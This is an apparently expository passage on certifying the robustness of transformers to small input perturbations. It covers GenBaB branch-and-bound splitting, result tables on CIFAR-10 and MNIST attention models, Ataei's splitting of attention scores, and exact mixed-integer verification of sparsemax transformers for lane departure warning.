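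*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended this procedure from ReLU networks to networks with exponentials, products and other smooth functions. The method, GenBaB, is part of αβ-CROWN. It also optimises the planes that bound products, using the family between the two McCormick planes, a family that Huang and colleagues later studied for transformers.

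Each cut in GenBaB shortens an interval, so the lines fit more closely, and excludes the inputs that belong to the other part. Suppose a part contains only inputs for which an intermediate value $z$ is at least $p$. For any $\beta \ge 0$, the term $\beta(p - z)$ is never positive on that part, so adding it to a lower bound on the margin keeps the bound sound there. The term raises the bound at inputs where $z < p$, which are outside the part. The verifier can therefore minimise over the whole perturbation set and still benefit from excluding those inputs.

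### Choosing where to split

The exponential has no obvious place for a cut, unlike a ReLU, which is linear on each side of zero. GenBaB chooses the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two parts. It computes these points in advance for a grid of intervals and looks them up in a table during verification. Building the table took about 12 minutes for the vision transformers and is done only once for each model.

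On $[-1, 1]$, the area between the exponential's chord and its midpoint tangent is 1.086. Splitting the interval at zero and bounding each half separately reduces the total area to 0.288. Splitting at the best point, near 0.16, reduces it to 0.266, so the exact position matters much less here than splitting the interval at all.

Choosing which value to cut matters more. Computing the full bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. For each candidate, it recomputes the linear bound only as far back as that value. It then substitutes the linear bounds it stored for that value during the first pass, which are in terms of the network's input. An older heuristic ignored the linear terms at this stage.

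Shi and colleagues measured the effect of each choice on image classifiers without attention. On a small network with sine activations, branch-and-bound with the older heuristic and cuts at the midpoint verified 9 of 100 images. The new way of choosing values raised this to 56, and the table of cutting points raised it to 60. On a network of the same size with GeLU activations, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the figures were 64, 74 and 82.

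### What splitting achieved on transformers

The transformer tests used small vision transformers with one or two layers and three or six heads, trained on CIFAR-10 images to resist attacks. Each pixel could change by up to 1/255. The tests excluded images that plain CROWN could already verify and images that an attack could make the model misclassify. The verifier had 300 seconds for each remaining image. The table shows how many images each method verified.

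| Layers, heads | Images | DeepT | Optimised slopes, no splitting | Splitting only ReLUs | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting verified most of the images that optimised slopes alone had left undecided, but nearly all the improvement came from splitting the ReLUs in the feed-forward layers. Also splitting the inputs of exponentials, products and divisions verified only one or two more images per model. The results are therefore strong evidence that branch-and-bound helps on transformers, but only weak evidence that splitting the softmax itself does.

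They also ran GenBaB on the three MNIST attention networks of Wei and colleagues, with 500 images and a change of 0.02 per pixel.

| Network | Wei and colleagues | Optimised slopes, no splitting | GenBaB | Not broken by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

The first column corresponds to the LSE\* results, which used a very slightly smaller change of 5/256 per pixel. Splitting nearly closed the gap on the small and medium networks. On the large network, splitting left more than half of the images undecided, and optimised slopes without splitting did worse than the fixed LSE\* planes.

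### Splitting the scores of a joint relaxation

Splitting and joint relaxation can be combined. Ataei cuts the interval of one attention score at its midpoint and solves the conic program on each part. The certificate for the head is the largest bound among the parts. A part needs no further work if its bound is no higher than the output at some known input, or if the solver proves that the part contains no inputs.

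As the score intervals shrink, the chord error and the uncertainty in the weights go to zero. The term $\eta R$ remains because it comes from products of query and key changes, which shrinking the score intervals doesn't control. The guaranteed error bound therefore goes to zero only if the query is fixed.

Cutting the score with the largest chord error is often a poor choice, because that error may be on a low-value key. Ataei's alternative uses only closed formulas to compute the theoretical error bound for both parts of every possible cut, then picks the cut whose worse part has the smallest bound.

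On one sentence, with a radius of 1% and up to 24 conic programs per head, cutting reduced the median distance between the certificate and the best attack from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range. Those runs used the rule based on the largest chord error, weighted by the size of the attention weight. On 72 of the heads, the theoretical rule left a median distance of 1.3%, compared with 2.9% for the chord-error rule. Each program takes about 22 seconds, so running 24 takes about nine minutes for one head and one sentence.

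### Replacing softmax with sparsemax

A designer who can change the network has another way to avoid the chord error. Sparsemax is an alternative to softmax that also turns scores into weights summing to 1, but it is piecewise linear:

$$a_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\; 0),$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights sum to 1. For scores 0.5 and 0, $\tau$ is $-0.25$ and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. For scores 1 and 0, the weights are exactly 1 and 0, where softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27.

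Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, used this property to verify small transformers without relaxing the attention function. They wrote the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Variables equal to 0 or 1 describe the order of the scores and which weights are positive, and quadratic constraints describe the division that gives $\tau$ and the products of queries, keys, weights and values. The solver looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. If it finishes, it returns the true robustness radius, up to numerical tolerance, and an input that attains it.

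The application was a lane departure warning, which uses one second of driving data to predict whether a car is about to leave its lane. Two additions made the solver faster. One computes an interval for each sparsemax weight from the extreme scores, using the same rule that gives the constant bounds for softmax. The other searches the perturbations in shells, starting with the smallest. The table gives times for five test inputs.

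| Method | Mean time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain program | 2,367 | 3,603 |
| With intervals for the weights | 950 | 2,937 |
| With shells of width 0.01 | 794 | 1,557 |
| With both | 223 | 644 |

The longest run of the plain program reached its time limit of about one hour without an exact answer.

Replacing softmax with sparsemax barely changed accuracy on this task. With one layer, the sparsemax transformer predicted the direction correctly 98.3% of the time and the softmax transformer 98.0%. With two layers, sparsemax reached 98.5% and softmax 98.6%.

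With exact radii, we can compare the robustness of architectures, because a small radius can't come from a loose bound. Liao and colleagues trained five transformers and five ordinary feed-forward networks of similar size and tested each on 20 inputs. The feed-forward networks were robust to a total change of 0.01 in all 100 tests, compared with 69 of 100 for the transformers, although the transformers were generally more accurate.

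The verified transformer had one layer and about 1,600 neurons, and only the last of ten time steps could change. It also used a simplified layer normalization that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Even with these restrictions, the program had about 2,500 variables restricted to 0 or 1. Sparsemax attention still multiplies queries by keys, and Ataei's reduction from the maximum cut problem still applies because a sparsemax weight also rises with its score. Solving times can therefore still grow exponentially with the size of the network. An existing softmax model would need retraining with sparsemax, and the verification result would apply only to the new network.
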